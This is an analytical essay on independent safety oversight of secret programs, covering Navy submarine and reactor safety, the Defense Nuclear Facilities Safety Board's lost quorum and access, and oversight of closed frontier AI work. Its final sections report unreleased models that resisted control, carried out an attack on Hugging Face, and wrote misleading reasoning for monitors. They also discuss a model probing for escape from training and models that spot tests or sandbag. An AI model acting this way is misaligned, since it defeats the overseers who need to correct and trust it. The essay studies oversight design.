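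Before a new or overhauled submarine goes on sea trials, its program manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying official. The manager is responsible for cost and schedule. Two other people must be present and agree: a representative of the technical authority, which sets the requirements and alone can approve exceptions, and one from the SUBSAFE office, which checks compliance. Any of the three can stop the process until the others resolve the problem. A second review follows the trials.

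Auditors also examine a sample of the work on each submarine before certification. In separate audits, they visit the shipyards, engineering offices and headquarters to see whether each organization is following the rules.

By the mid-1980s these checks were weakening. Audits and several failures of SUBSAFE components led the Navy to order a review by senior engineers. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 made the review more urgent. The reviewers found complacency "fostered by past success," and that people had begun to treat requirements as goals. The Navy had made the safety office more independent in 1985. The episode is good evidence that the audits worked, but also that a strong program can decay within about twenty years without an accident to warn anyone.

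### Submarine losses before and after

From 1915 to 1963, the Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat, or one every three years. In the forty years before Sullivan testified, it lost one, Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. At the earlier rate, it would have lost about thirteen.

Sullivan told Congress that the Navy had never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine, which is true because Scorpion was not certified. He added that the evidence on Scorpion's loss pointed to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have prevented. That is plausible, since the program does not cover weapons or fire, but nobody has conclusively established the cause. The protection also spread slowly. Five years after Thresher was lost, the Navy was still sending uncertified submarines to sea, with limits on their depth and maneuvers.

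The long comparison also makes SUBSAFE look more effective than it was. Most of the sixteen earlier losses were diesel boats of much older design, and better hulls and training would have saved some of their successors even without SUBSAFE. It is fairer to compare only nuclear submarines. The Navy lost two in the fourteen years after Nautilus first sailed and none in the next thirty-five. SUBSAFE probably deserves much of the credit, though crews and designers were also gaining experience with a new kind of ship.

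### Why the Navy's methods worked

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) presented both Navy programs as models for NASA. It argued that the people who set and waive safety requirements should be independent of the managers responsible for budgets and launch dates. NASA's shuttle managers controlled safety requirements as well as budget and schedule, and over 22 years they had come to treat foam strikes on the shuttle as a maintenance problem. NASA lost two shuttle crews even though it was far more open to the public than Naval Reactors.

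The board's explanation fits SUBSAFE better than Naval Reactors, which manages its own projects as well as their safety. In both programs, someone with technical knowledge can refuse to let a ship sail. The Naval Reactors director personally authorizes the first startup of each new ship's reactor, after a headquarters team has examined the crew. On Thresher, by contrast, inspections of the pipe joints had to fit around the schedule.

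The Navy could also define its hazards. Engineers know what a flooded compartment or an overheated core looks like, and they can test a pipe at the pressure it will face. By 2003 Naval Reactors had built 27 plant designs and could use 5,400 reactor-years of experience to write requirements for the next one. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb had no comparable experience to learn from.

The people who run the reactors also share the risk. Submarine crews sleep near the reactor and depend on it for air and water, and designers and senior managers routinely join sea trials. This gives them a stronger personal reason to report a bad valve than Hanford's managers had to worry about contamination in the milk children drank thirty miles downwind.

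### Objections to the model

Rickover ran the program for more than three decades, and its success may have depended on his unusual ability and stubbornness. The system also relies heavily on the director's judgment, because the director settles every serious dispute. But Rickover's successors have kept the program's safety record intact since 1982, including about 2,200 reactor-years since the NASA study alone. That suggests he built an organization that could manage without him. It is weaker evidence about what would happen under a bad director, whom the eight-year term would also protect.

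Another objection is that the reactors are easier to keep safe than most dangerous machines. They are small and stable, and they can adjust to many disturbances before an operator has to act. This is partly because of the program's own choices, since Rickover's group tried a liquid-metal-cooled reactor on the submarine Seawolf in 1957, then chose pressurized water for every later ship. The reactors also have to withstand battle shock and frequent changes in power. Even so, an organization whose technology fails quickly, as the shuttle's did, could copy the Navy's training and paperwork and still have little time to recover from a mistake.

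The Navy's secrecy about Thresher is harder to defend. The Navy put the court of inquiry's recommendations into its requirements soon after the accident, so repairs did not have to wait for publication, but outsiders could not check whether the court had found the right cause. In *55 Years After Thresher Disaster, Navy Still Keeps Secrets on Sub Loss* (2018), acoustic analyst Rule recalls that Navy commanders tried to make him change his testimony about recordings from the Navy's underwater listening system. The court distrusted the recordings and relied more on witnesses and an escort ship's log. If something other than a burst pipe started the accident, the Navy may have spent years concentrating on the wrong fault, although a better system for blowing the ballast tanks would have helped either way.

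The Navy began a declassification review in 1998 but, according to Lawfare, decided in 2012 not to publish the Thresher records, even though it had declassified up to 75 percent of them. In a memo quoted in The Day's *Retired submariner hopes to shine new light on sinking of the Thresher*, the Navy argued that publicity would be "unnecessarily traumatic" for the families and that the material added little to the historical record. The U.S. Naval Institute (2020) found that only 19 of the more than 1,700 pages of testimony were public, though witnesses had given some of that testimony in front of reporters in 1963.

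James Bryant, a retired captain who had commanded a Thresher-class submarine, sued for the records of the Thresher inquiry in 2019. The next year, a federal judge found that the government was being too cautious and ordered the Navy to start releasing them. The records show that the Navy had never tested the emergency ballast system at the greater depths where Thresher operated. Bryant said in USNI News' *Panel* (2021) that submarine safety instructors could now teach from the inquiry's record. The Navy had used Thresher to teach safety for decades while most of that record stayed closed.

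## The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

Naval Reactors regulated itself and kept a good safety record. DOE also regulated its own weapons plants, with much worse results, and in September 1988 Congress set up the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) to examine them from outside. The board has a legal right to see secret work and can make the secretary of energy answer its findings in public, but it can't order a plant to change anything. It worked this way for about three decades, but since early 2025 it has lost nearly all its members and some of its access.

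### Why Congress stopped relying on self-regulation

For most of the Cold War, production came before safety at the plants. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a Government Accountability Office review that draws on a Library of Congress history, explains why lawmakers began to doubt that DOE could keep its plants safe without outside oversight. The Cold War was winding down, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had damaged public trust in nuclear safety. The Hanford documents released in 1986 added to lawmakers' doubts.

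In 1987 a National Academies committee that had studied the weapons reactors reported that DOE relied almost entirely on its contractors to find safety problems. The committee recommended independent oversight from outside the department.

The Savannah River Site in South Carolina, whose reactors made plutonium and tritium for weapons, illustrated the problem. In the autumn of 1988, as the new law was taking effect, congressional investigators released a 1985 memo by an employee of DuPont, which operated the site. The memo listed 30 significant reactor incidents going back to the 1950s. The public had heard of almost none of them. DuPont replied that it had reported them to the government.

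Outsiders had found contamination much earlier at Rocky Flats, a factory near Denver that shaped plutonium into pits. In May 1969 a fire spread through its glove boxes, sealed cabinets where workers handle plutonium through built-in gloves. Edward Martell, a chemist at a nearby atmospheric research center, then tested soil outside the fence and found plutonium. The AEC traced most of it to drums of waste oil that had been leaking for years. In June 1989, after Congress had created the board but before it opened, the FBI raided Rocky Flats to look for evidence of environmental crimes. The contractor, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty and paid an $18.5 million fine.

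Congress made the board an adviser and left the secretary of energy in charge of both running and regulating the weapons plants. It could have required the plants to get licenses from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as civilian reactors do. Congress revisited this choice in 1997, when DOE was considering outside regulation. A law passed that year, reprinted on govinfo, required the board to assess whether its work was still needed. DOE never handed the plants over to an outside regulator.

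### Who sits on the board and what they can see

DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023) sets the rules for the Board's membership. The president nominates five civilian experts in nuclear safety, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. None may work for DOE or its contractors or have a significant financial relationship with them. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the president choose.

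These rules avoid some weaknesses of the cleared advisory committees. Unlike the AEC, which picked the members of its reactor committee, DOE doesn't pick the board's members. It also can't end the board's work by dropping a contract, as the Pentagon did with JASON.

The secretary must give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information that the board considers necessary. The secretary may refuse information only to a person who lacks the right clearance or doesn't need it for their duties. The board can also issue subpoenas, which a federal court can enforce, and can set binding requirements for the secretary to send it reports, including classified ones.

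A staff of about 110, roughly two thirds of them in technical jobs, does most of the board's work. Some are resident inspectors who live near the plants. GAO lists resident inspectors at Hanford, Los Alamos, Pantex, Savannah River and Oak Ridge, five of the ten sites the board covers. They watch hazardous work and write weekly reports, which the board publishes. Engineers who cover the other five sites remotely report monthly. Workers can also bring safety allegations directly to the board.

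A resident inspector is already on site to notice a tank in the wrong place, whereas Segrè had to wait for an unrelated problem to justify visiting Oak Ridge. The inspector's colleagues can also read the safety calculations. For example, designers of a new plutonium plant at Savannah River assumed that workers would see, hear or smell a spill or fire and get out before receiving any radiation. The board pointed out that other DOE plutonium plants did not rely on this assumption, and required DOE to explain it.

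### How a recommendation works

The board's strongest tool is a formal recommendation to the secretary. The law sets a timetable:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The board sends the secretary a draft | At least 30 days before the final version |
| The board publishes the final version | Promptly, with 30 days for public comment |
| The secretary accepts or rejects it in a published reply | 45 days, or 90 with an extension |
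| After a rejection, the board reaffirms or revises it, and the secretary makes a final decision | 30 days from the board's notice |
| After an acceptance, the secretary sends the board a plan | 90 days, or 135 with an extension |
| DOE completes the plan | One year, or longer if it explains the delay to Congress |

Without extensions, DOE has about a year and a half from the first draft of a recommendation to the finished repair. A secretary who rejects a recommendation has to publish the reasons and send them to six congressional committees. The law protects classified information from publication, but Congress can still receive it. In 1956 the AEC could withhold its reactor committee's warning about the plant near Detroit, but a secretary who withheld a formal recommendation would be breaking the law.

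If the board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health, it sends its recommendation to the president and the secretary at the same time. The secretary then advises the president, who decides. The board must promptly publish the recommendation, except for any classified sections, and the president must tell Congress the decision and the reasons for it.

### What the board cannot do

The board does not license plants, write binding safety rules, fine contractors or order a shutdown. It must review the design of each new plant before construction begins, but its review cannot legally delay the work. The secretary can accept a recommendation and later report to the president and Congress that DOE can't afford to carry it out, or that doing so would interfere with meeting the required number of weapons.

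Congress excluded the Navy's reactor program and the transport of nuclear explosives and materials from the board's authority. It also excluded the safety of the weapons themselves, so the board cannot examine whether a warhead's design is safe and could not have taken up Peurifoy's complaint that a fire might set off an old bomb. The law does entitle the board to any information about weapons that it needs for its other duties, so it can examine how workers at Pantex take a warhead apart.

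### A rejected recommendation and an accepted one

DOE rejected the board's Recommendation 2019-2, on the tritium plants at Savannah River. The board issued it in 2019 because it was concerned that a serious accident, such as a fire started by an earthquake, could give large radiation doses to people working elsewhere on the site. AllGov's undated profile, *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, says that DOE has never formally rejected a recommendation, which is no longer true.

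On October 4, 2023, the board required DOE to report every year on its progress in upgrading the tritium plants' safety systems and finishing the related analyses. So DOE was making at least some improvements, even though it had rejected the recommendation. In November 2025 the board's staff were still reviewing whether the site was ready for a tritium emergency. DOE's 2026 report was due on April 4, but the board had not received it by July 10, so seven years after its recommendation it had no current account of how well the plants protected nearby workers.

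DOE accepted Recommendation 2020-1, which concerned its nuclear safety requirements, in 2021. Five years later, it had still not delivered some of the work it had promised the board in its plan. The number of accepted recommendations is therefore a poor measure of the board's success, because it doesn't show how many problems DOE has fixed.

The board made its most recent formal recommendation in January 2024. It had found that Los Alamos had not analyzed some accidents that could happen when moving radioactive material around the site, such as a truck going off a steep cliff. It asked DOE to correct the laboratory's safety document and strengthen its rules for such transport. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), an April presentation by a DOE official, lists this recommendation and the two earlier ones as continuing priorities.

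Much of the board's influence comes through less formal channels. In fiscal year 2024 it sent 20 letters with technical reports on safety problems, 10 of which required a reply. It also reviewed allegations from workers about the quality of parts that keep nuclear explosives safe at Pantex, and in October 2025 it sent DOE the results, with 19 possible improvements. DOE could easily have ignored the workers if they had complained only to their managers.

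### Cost, delay and duplication

The main complaints about the board are that it costs money, slows work and repeats what DOE's own safety offices do. In 2017 its chairman, Sean Sullivan, privately proposed to the White House budget office that the government abolish it, arguing among other things that DOE could oversee itself. His view deserves some weight because he had seen the board's work from the inside.

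The board creates work for DOE, which gives it more than 3,000 documents a year, according to Sosson. Engineers who answer its questions have less time for other work, including repairs. The board can also recommend an expensive upgrade to protect against an accident that may never happen.

Congress has tried to limit these costs. A 2013 law requires the board to assess risk when it makes a recommendation and to give the secretary a draft to comment on. The board must also consider whether its proposals are technically and economically feasible. It can't stop construction, so its objections cause delays only if DOE decides they are worth addressing.

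Supporters reply that the board saves money by finding problems early, when they are cheaper to fix. Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, quotes the Alliance for Nuclear Accountability, a coalition of advocacy groups, as saying that past recommendations saved millions of dollars by preventing accidents and by leading DOE to change or cancel buildings. Such savings are plausible when a flaw is found on a blueprint, but hard to verify for accidents that did not happen.

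The argument that the board duplicates DOE's own safety oversight is weaker. DOE has capable staff in its safety offices, but they answer to the same secretary who has to deliver the weapons. GAO suggests that Congress made the board independent of DOE because internal overseers might trade safety off against the program's other goals. The Navy avoided some of that problem by giving its internal safety authorities the power to stop work. DOE's plants also had internal overseers, but they did not prevent the problems at Savannah River and Rocky Flats.

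Although the board was independent of DOE, it was badly run for a time. In separate outside assessments in 2018, the National Academy of Public Administration and the board's inspector general found that its members were divided and morale was low. They attributed many of the board's problems to the members' poor relations with each other. Staff satisfaction rose from about 39 out of 100 in 2017 to 70 by 2024, and by 2025 the board had fully carried out 36 of 41 management recommendations from its outside reviewers.

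### Order 140.1

In May 2018, while the board was divided, DOE issued Order 140.1, which changed how DOE staff and contractors were to deal with the board. Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites* reports that the order sharply limited the board's access to contractors, who do most of the work at the plants. DOE also claimed the right to decide what access the board should have and to withhold documents about decisions DOE had not yet made. At a public hearing, the deputy secretary tried to convince the members that DOE meant to preserve their access, but they remained unconvinced.

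Congress sided with the board. Under a law passed in December 2019, the secretary may refuse information only to people who lack the required clearance or do not need the information. The board and DOE must now each report to Congress twice a year on refusals of written requests. Congress also barred the board from publishing protected information about DOE's internal deliberations, a ban that makes sense only if the board is entitled to receive that information.

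GAO concluded in 2020 that DOE had been wrong to claim control over the board's access. DOE revised the order, and in February 2022 it signed a memorandum of understanding with the board on access and communication. The dispute seemed settled for the next few years.

### How the board lost its quorum

The board has not had all five members since 2017. It needs a quorum of three to take most formal actions. It fell below three in October 2023, after a resignation, and regained its quorum in July 2024, when the Senate confirmed Patricia Lee. Lee is a radiation protection specialist who had spent two decades in leadership jobs at Savannah River's laboratory. According to DNFSB's *Press Releases*, President Biden had first announced that he would nominate her in February 2023, 17 months before she was confirmed. In May 2024 he announced another nominee, William White, who never joined the board.

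The chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025, leaving Lee and the acting chairman, Thomas Summers. When Summers's second term ended that October, Lee became the only member. The board lost its quorum on January 31, 2025, and Lee's term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025).

The same 2019 law that protected the board's access contributed to this problem. It generally barred members from staying after their terms expired, which officials told GAO was meant to move out members who did not cooperate. The law made an exception for a member whose departure would cause the board to lose its quorum. But by October 2025 the board was down to two members and had already lost its quorum, so Summers could not use the exception.

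Congress also let the chair use most of the board's powers, in consultation with another member, for one year after a quorum is lost. The board issued its January 2024 recommendation during the first such period. GAO warned in September 2025 that after a year the board would essentially be able to give only nonbinding advice. Officials told GAO that the board could no longer make formal recommendations or hold hearings, although the statute allows fewer than three members to hold hearings.

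The year ran out at the end of January 2026, but the power to make recommendations had probably lapsed earlier. During a gap, the chair can make a recommendation only if another member agrees, and after October 18, 2025, there was no other member. The process for bringing an urgent threat to the president starts with a formal recommendation, so it appears to be closed as well. Lee or the staff could still write to the White House about a danger, but the statute would not require the president to reply.

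In September 2025, the Alliance for Nuclear Accountability (2025) urged Republicans on the Senate Armed Services Committee to press for a nominee before Summers left. The board had already sent the White House a list of candidates from both parties. *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2025), published in November, found that the Senate had received no nominations. The law gives a president 180 days after a term expires to nominate someone or explain the delay to the Armed Services Committee, but sets no penalty for leaving the seat empty.

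In July 2026, ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog* still described Lee as the board's only member. In November, the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) blamed the White House for not nominating enough people.

### The access dispute of 2026

DNFSB (2026) told Congress on January 6 that DOE had not formally refused it any information in the previous six months, though DOE had often been slow to respond. Within weeks, DOE's weapons branch, NNSA, began ending access that the board's staff had enjoyed for years. NNSA shut them out of a regular safety call with its sites and stopped sending them reports from the Nevada test site.

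On March 10, Sosson and James McConnell, a senior NNSA official, sent a memo to the managers of DOE's field offices. They told the managers to withhold anything the board requested that might fall outside the board's authority and to refer such requests to headquarters and the lawyers.

Sosson and McConnell wrote that DOE had to cooperate with the board but also had to protect the president's and secretary's right to deliberate in private. They argued that the board could review only safety standards already in force, not drafts. They also pointed out that the board has no authority over nonnuclear buildings or the safety of atomic weapons, and that field offices had complained that its staff asked for too much.

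DNFSB (2026) published the memo with Lee's April 29 letter to the energy secretary, Chris Wright, in which she disputed most of it. She objected that the memo quoted the sentence excluding weapons safety from the board's functions but left out the next one, in which Congress gave the board access to any weapons information it needs. The memo's restriction on drafts was much like the one in Order 140.1, which Congress had responded to in 2019.

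Lee is more persuasive than DOE on drafts and weapons information. DOE's position is stronger on buildings with no defense nuclear work, which are outside the board's authority, because DOE can argue that no one on the board's staff needs information unrelated to the board's duties. But Congress gave the board access to whatever "the Board considers necessary," and a field manager who removes the nonnuclear parts of a report may not know which of them affect a nuclear building.

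Some DOE officials also cited the board's lack of a quorum as a reason for not answering. Lee replied that DOE's duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum, and that before Summers left, he had delegated to senior staff the power to require reports. The delegation may be open to challenge, because the functions the statute expressly lets a chair delegate concern staffing, organization and spending. But the lack of a quorum can't explain all the missing reports. One of them, an annual report on preventing accidental chain reactions, was due in January 2026 under a requirement the board imposed in 2022, when it had a quorum.

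Lee asked Wright to respond by May 30, and he did not. On July 10, DNFSB (2026) told Congress that its access problems were "the most significant in its history." It listed eight explicit refusals in the first half of the year:

- the regular safety call between NNSA and its sites;
- complete versions of the Nevada managers' reports, which now arrived with parts blacked out;
- a complete schedule of safety analyses at the Nevada site;
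- weekly highlights from Y-12 at Oak Ridge;
- planning meetings about repairs and new buildings, which the staff had observed for a decade;
- NNSA experts' reviews of two requests for permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety rules at Pantex;
- meetings about subcritical experiments, which use plutonium but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction;
- schedules for those experiments.

NNSA had approved the two Pantex exemptions but called its experts' reviews "intended strictly for internal purposes." The board therefore could not check the technical reasons for the exemptions.

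Other requests had gone unanswered for months. In one case, the board's staff wanted to review the electrical testers that workers at Pantex use on nuclear explosives, because a stray current could be dangerous. The staff had already requested 33 documents and held two meetings when NNSA paused its cooperation on March 11, the day after the memo. NNSA said it needed to consider whether the board had authority over the subject, and it had not given an answer by July. The law seems to allow the board to examine this risk when it arises from work at a plant.

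The board also could not see many of the safety rules that DOE was rewriting. On August 13, DOE announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 of its directives and canceled four. DOE described it as a move from checking procedures to holding contractors responsible for results. The change could remove some useless paperwork, but it makes accurate reporting by contractors more important. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) on November 20 asked DOE's acting inspector general to investigate whether the changes weakened safety, ended standard reporting of injuries and gave contractors too much influence.

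In September a bipartisan committee of the New Mexico legislature also objected, unanimously approving letters to Wright and President Trump. nuclear-news' *New Mexico lawmakers warn of 'urgent threat' over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls* (2026) reports that the letters protested the weaker safety requirements and the obstruction of the board. Los Alamos is in New Mexico, as is the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, where DOE buries plutonium-contaminated waste.

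### Fires in the glove boxes at Los Alamos

Los Alamos now makes plutonium pits in a building called PF-4 and is supposed to reach 30 a year by 2030. On October 10, 2025, the board sent DOE a review of the building's safety analysis. The board found that DOE was giving new production equipment priority over safety repairs, and that some of the analysis rested on assumptions that nobody could verify technically. DOE had delayed improvements to the glove boxes and to post-earthquake fire protection.

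The board and DOE have also disagreed for years about how to keep plutonium inside the building in an accident. The board favors fans and filters that would keep working and clean the air before it escaped. DOE prefers to rely on the building itself to contain the plutonium. That approach doesn't depend on machinery that might fail, but it could let some unfiltered air out.

In June 2026 a glove box in PF-4 caught fire. The board called it the fourth preventable glove box fire there since 2023 (Horwath, 2026, *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*). Most of the building's glove boxes lacked the automatic fire suppression that DOE requires. The delayed earthquake protection would not necessarily have prevented this fire. But plutonium can burn, and the 1969 fire at Rocky Flats spread through glove boxes like these.

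After the fires, the board's staff could still see that the same kind of accident kept happening, compare the building with DOE's own requirements and tell Congress. They could not make Los Alamos install the missing equipment or stop work until it did. Without a quorum, the board could not even issue a formal recommendation that Wright would have to answer.

The staff are still finding problems at other sites. ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two 'near misses' in August, DNFSB says* (2026) describes a September staff report on two narrowly avoided accidents at the New Mexico waste site. The staff are in a weaker position in Nevada, where the board has no resident inspector and depends more on the documents and meetings that NNSA has restricted. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site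 as of late November.

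## Who reviews secret AI work now, and what has been proposed

Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of Claude and ChatGPT, have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article for the news site Axios based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep the most advanced models for internal deployment (use inside the company) instead of releasing them.

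Keeping a model internal stops outsiders from misusing it, but also from testing it. Models can also do harm before they are released. Unreleased models carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so Mills's article is better evidence that the debate exists than of how many people are on each side.

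### Company secrets and government secrets

A company can choose who sees its secrets, usually under a confidentiality agreement, while clearance rules kept the head of a nuclear weapons plant from making that choice. In principle, this makes outside review of a company's secret AI work much easier to arrange, but the company has to consent.

The reasons for secrecy also differ. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Governments classify information for reasons like the first. Commercial secrecy protects the company's business, although a company may also believe that helping its rivals go faster would make everyone less safe.

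A government project would bring back the older kind of secrecy. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (Tschirhart and Stockton, April 2025) describes similar calls from Washington to Silicon Valley and examines what such a project would need to protect its model weights, the files of numbers needed to run a model.

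The security envisioned for a secret AI project resembles that at Los Alamos. The most sensitive work would take place in guarded buildings with no connection to outside networks, and few people would have access to more than one working area. Background checks could take months or years. By some measures, nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, which might prevent many of them from passing. Sella Nevo, a security researcher, said in an interview that only small groups working directly with the weights would need the strictest rules. But outside reviewers examining the model itself would presumably need the same clearances, so they and the project would compete for the few people who could get them.

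Tschirhart and Stockton treated a secret AI project as hypothetical, as did a detailed safety plan for one published in September 2025. A year later, the Trump administration signed a voluntary accord with the leading AI companies that left them in charge of their own models. A classified project could exist without being announced, since most of Congress funded the first Manhattan Project without knowing what it was.

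### METR's access to the companies

The best-documented outside reviews of closed AI work come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR also investigated the agents' behavior in the Hugging Face attack and published its findings.

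METR's access has varied between reviews. For its pre-release review of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to run a few of its own tests. Anthropic did not pay for the work but could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access."

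In its largest assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors could develop new ones faster than anyone can check them. AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between August 12 and October 29, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and interviewed researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer.

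Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the speedup had been as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. The main benchmark analysis gave a speedup of 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

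Readers can't tell from the published benchmarks alone whether Anthropic had barely sped up or had nearly tripled its pace. METR also relied on other evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

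METR's terms were still better than those AEC scientists had, when people downwind of Hanford did not know that a report existed. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted something, and explain whether a conclusion depended on the redacted material. But it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

A second review from the same day shows why it helps for an outsider to read the private version. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had written that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under two, and that the company added that it could plausibly exceed two. The public sentence was not false, but it gave readers little sense of how close to two the company thought it was. METR calculated that one of the leading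 indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had already disagreed with Anthropic in May, when it reviewed the same part of the company's February report and wrote that it did not "adequately support its conclusion" (METR, 2026). Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the overall risk.

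In each of these reviews, METR's staff see the evidence the company agrees to show them, and they can object in public. The company decides whether to respond and whether to continue the work. The closest nuclear precedent is the Navy's practice of voluntarily sending its reactor designs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. METR publishes much more than the Commission's reviewers did, but Anthropic could end the arrangement, as the Pentagon ended its contract with JASON.

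### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that its voluntary standards include independent audits and protections against models entering systems they are not supposed to. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

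The accord had no deadlines at first. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and met on December 3 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

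- By December 31, 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways," according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The Hugging Face attack fits this description of unexpected access fairly well.

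The internal teams resemble Herbert Parker's radiation monitors at Hanford, who worked for the company whose plant they measured. The auditors will be outsiders, but each company hires its own, just as the AEC chose the members of its reactor committee. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. None of the five commitments requires a company to publish the auditor's findings, respond to them or stop work because of them. A company could choose to do all three, and White House attention would make an unfavorable audit awkward to ignore. But under these commitments, the company would make the final decision if it disagreed with its auditor about a dangerous model.

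### A plan for a government project

The most detailed plan for safety inside a closed AI project is Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which considers a project that the US government would run itself. She asks how to make such a project less dangerous, and in particular how to keep open the option of stopping it, but takes no position on whether the United States should start one.

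Her plan depends on a board of civilian technical experts, chosen much like the members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. They would have the same access to people, data centers and information as on-site contractors. The energy secretary can reject the nuclear board's advice, but Congress would give the new board the power to forbid the project from training a larger model or using a finished one for certain kinds of research.

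Two groups inside the project would support the board. An audit team, perhaps under a special inspector general, would check that staff follow the safety rules and look for ways the rules could fail. This is similar to the red team that Ord thought the atomic bomb project should have had. A separate risk team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage but would not help decide how to respond. Hastings-Woodhouse separates estimating the risk from deciding how to respond because people who are weighing a risk against the benefits of going ahead may unintentionally bias their estimate.

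### One model from plan to use

If the project wanted to train a model with four times the effective compute of its last one, staff would have to report this to the board, the auditors and the risk team. (Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as well as raw computing power.) Staff would also have to report at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. The project would set the thresholds for reporting well below those for stopping, so that the board would hear about a problem while it still had time to consider what to do.

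Before training, the technical team presents a safety case to the board, and the risk team presents its estimates. The board can approve the training run only by a supermajority. With five members and a two-thirds rule, approval would take four votes, so any two members could block the run.

Suppose a junior engineer notices during training that the model is looking for a way out of its training environment. He doesn't need his manager's permission to call a designated senior colleague, who halts the training. The project has kept her away from the model so that it can't talk her out of acting. Within an hour, the engineer sends a written justification to the compliance and risk teams. If they find it credible, it goes to the board and a senior official a few hours later. Even if the board learns that a badly configured test caused the behavior, the team has to present a new safety case before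 training resumes. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against a quick patch, because training a model not to do something when people are watching may only teach it to hide the behavior.

**After initial training.** The board votes again before the team begins fine-tuning the model for particular tasks and adding safety features.

The team now wants to use the model internally for AI research. The model has passed its safety tests, but a capable model may recognize a test and behave well, or deliberately perform poorly, until it is over, so the board can't treat good results as proof of safety. The board could let staff use the model to study safety but not to build a more powerful successor.

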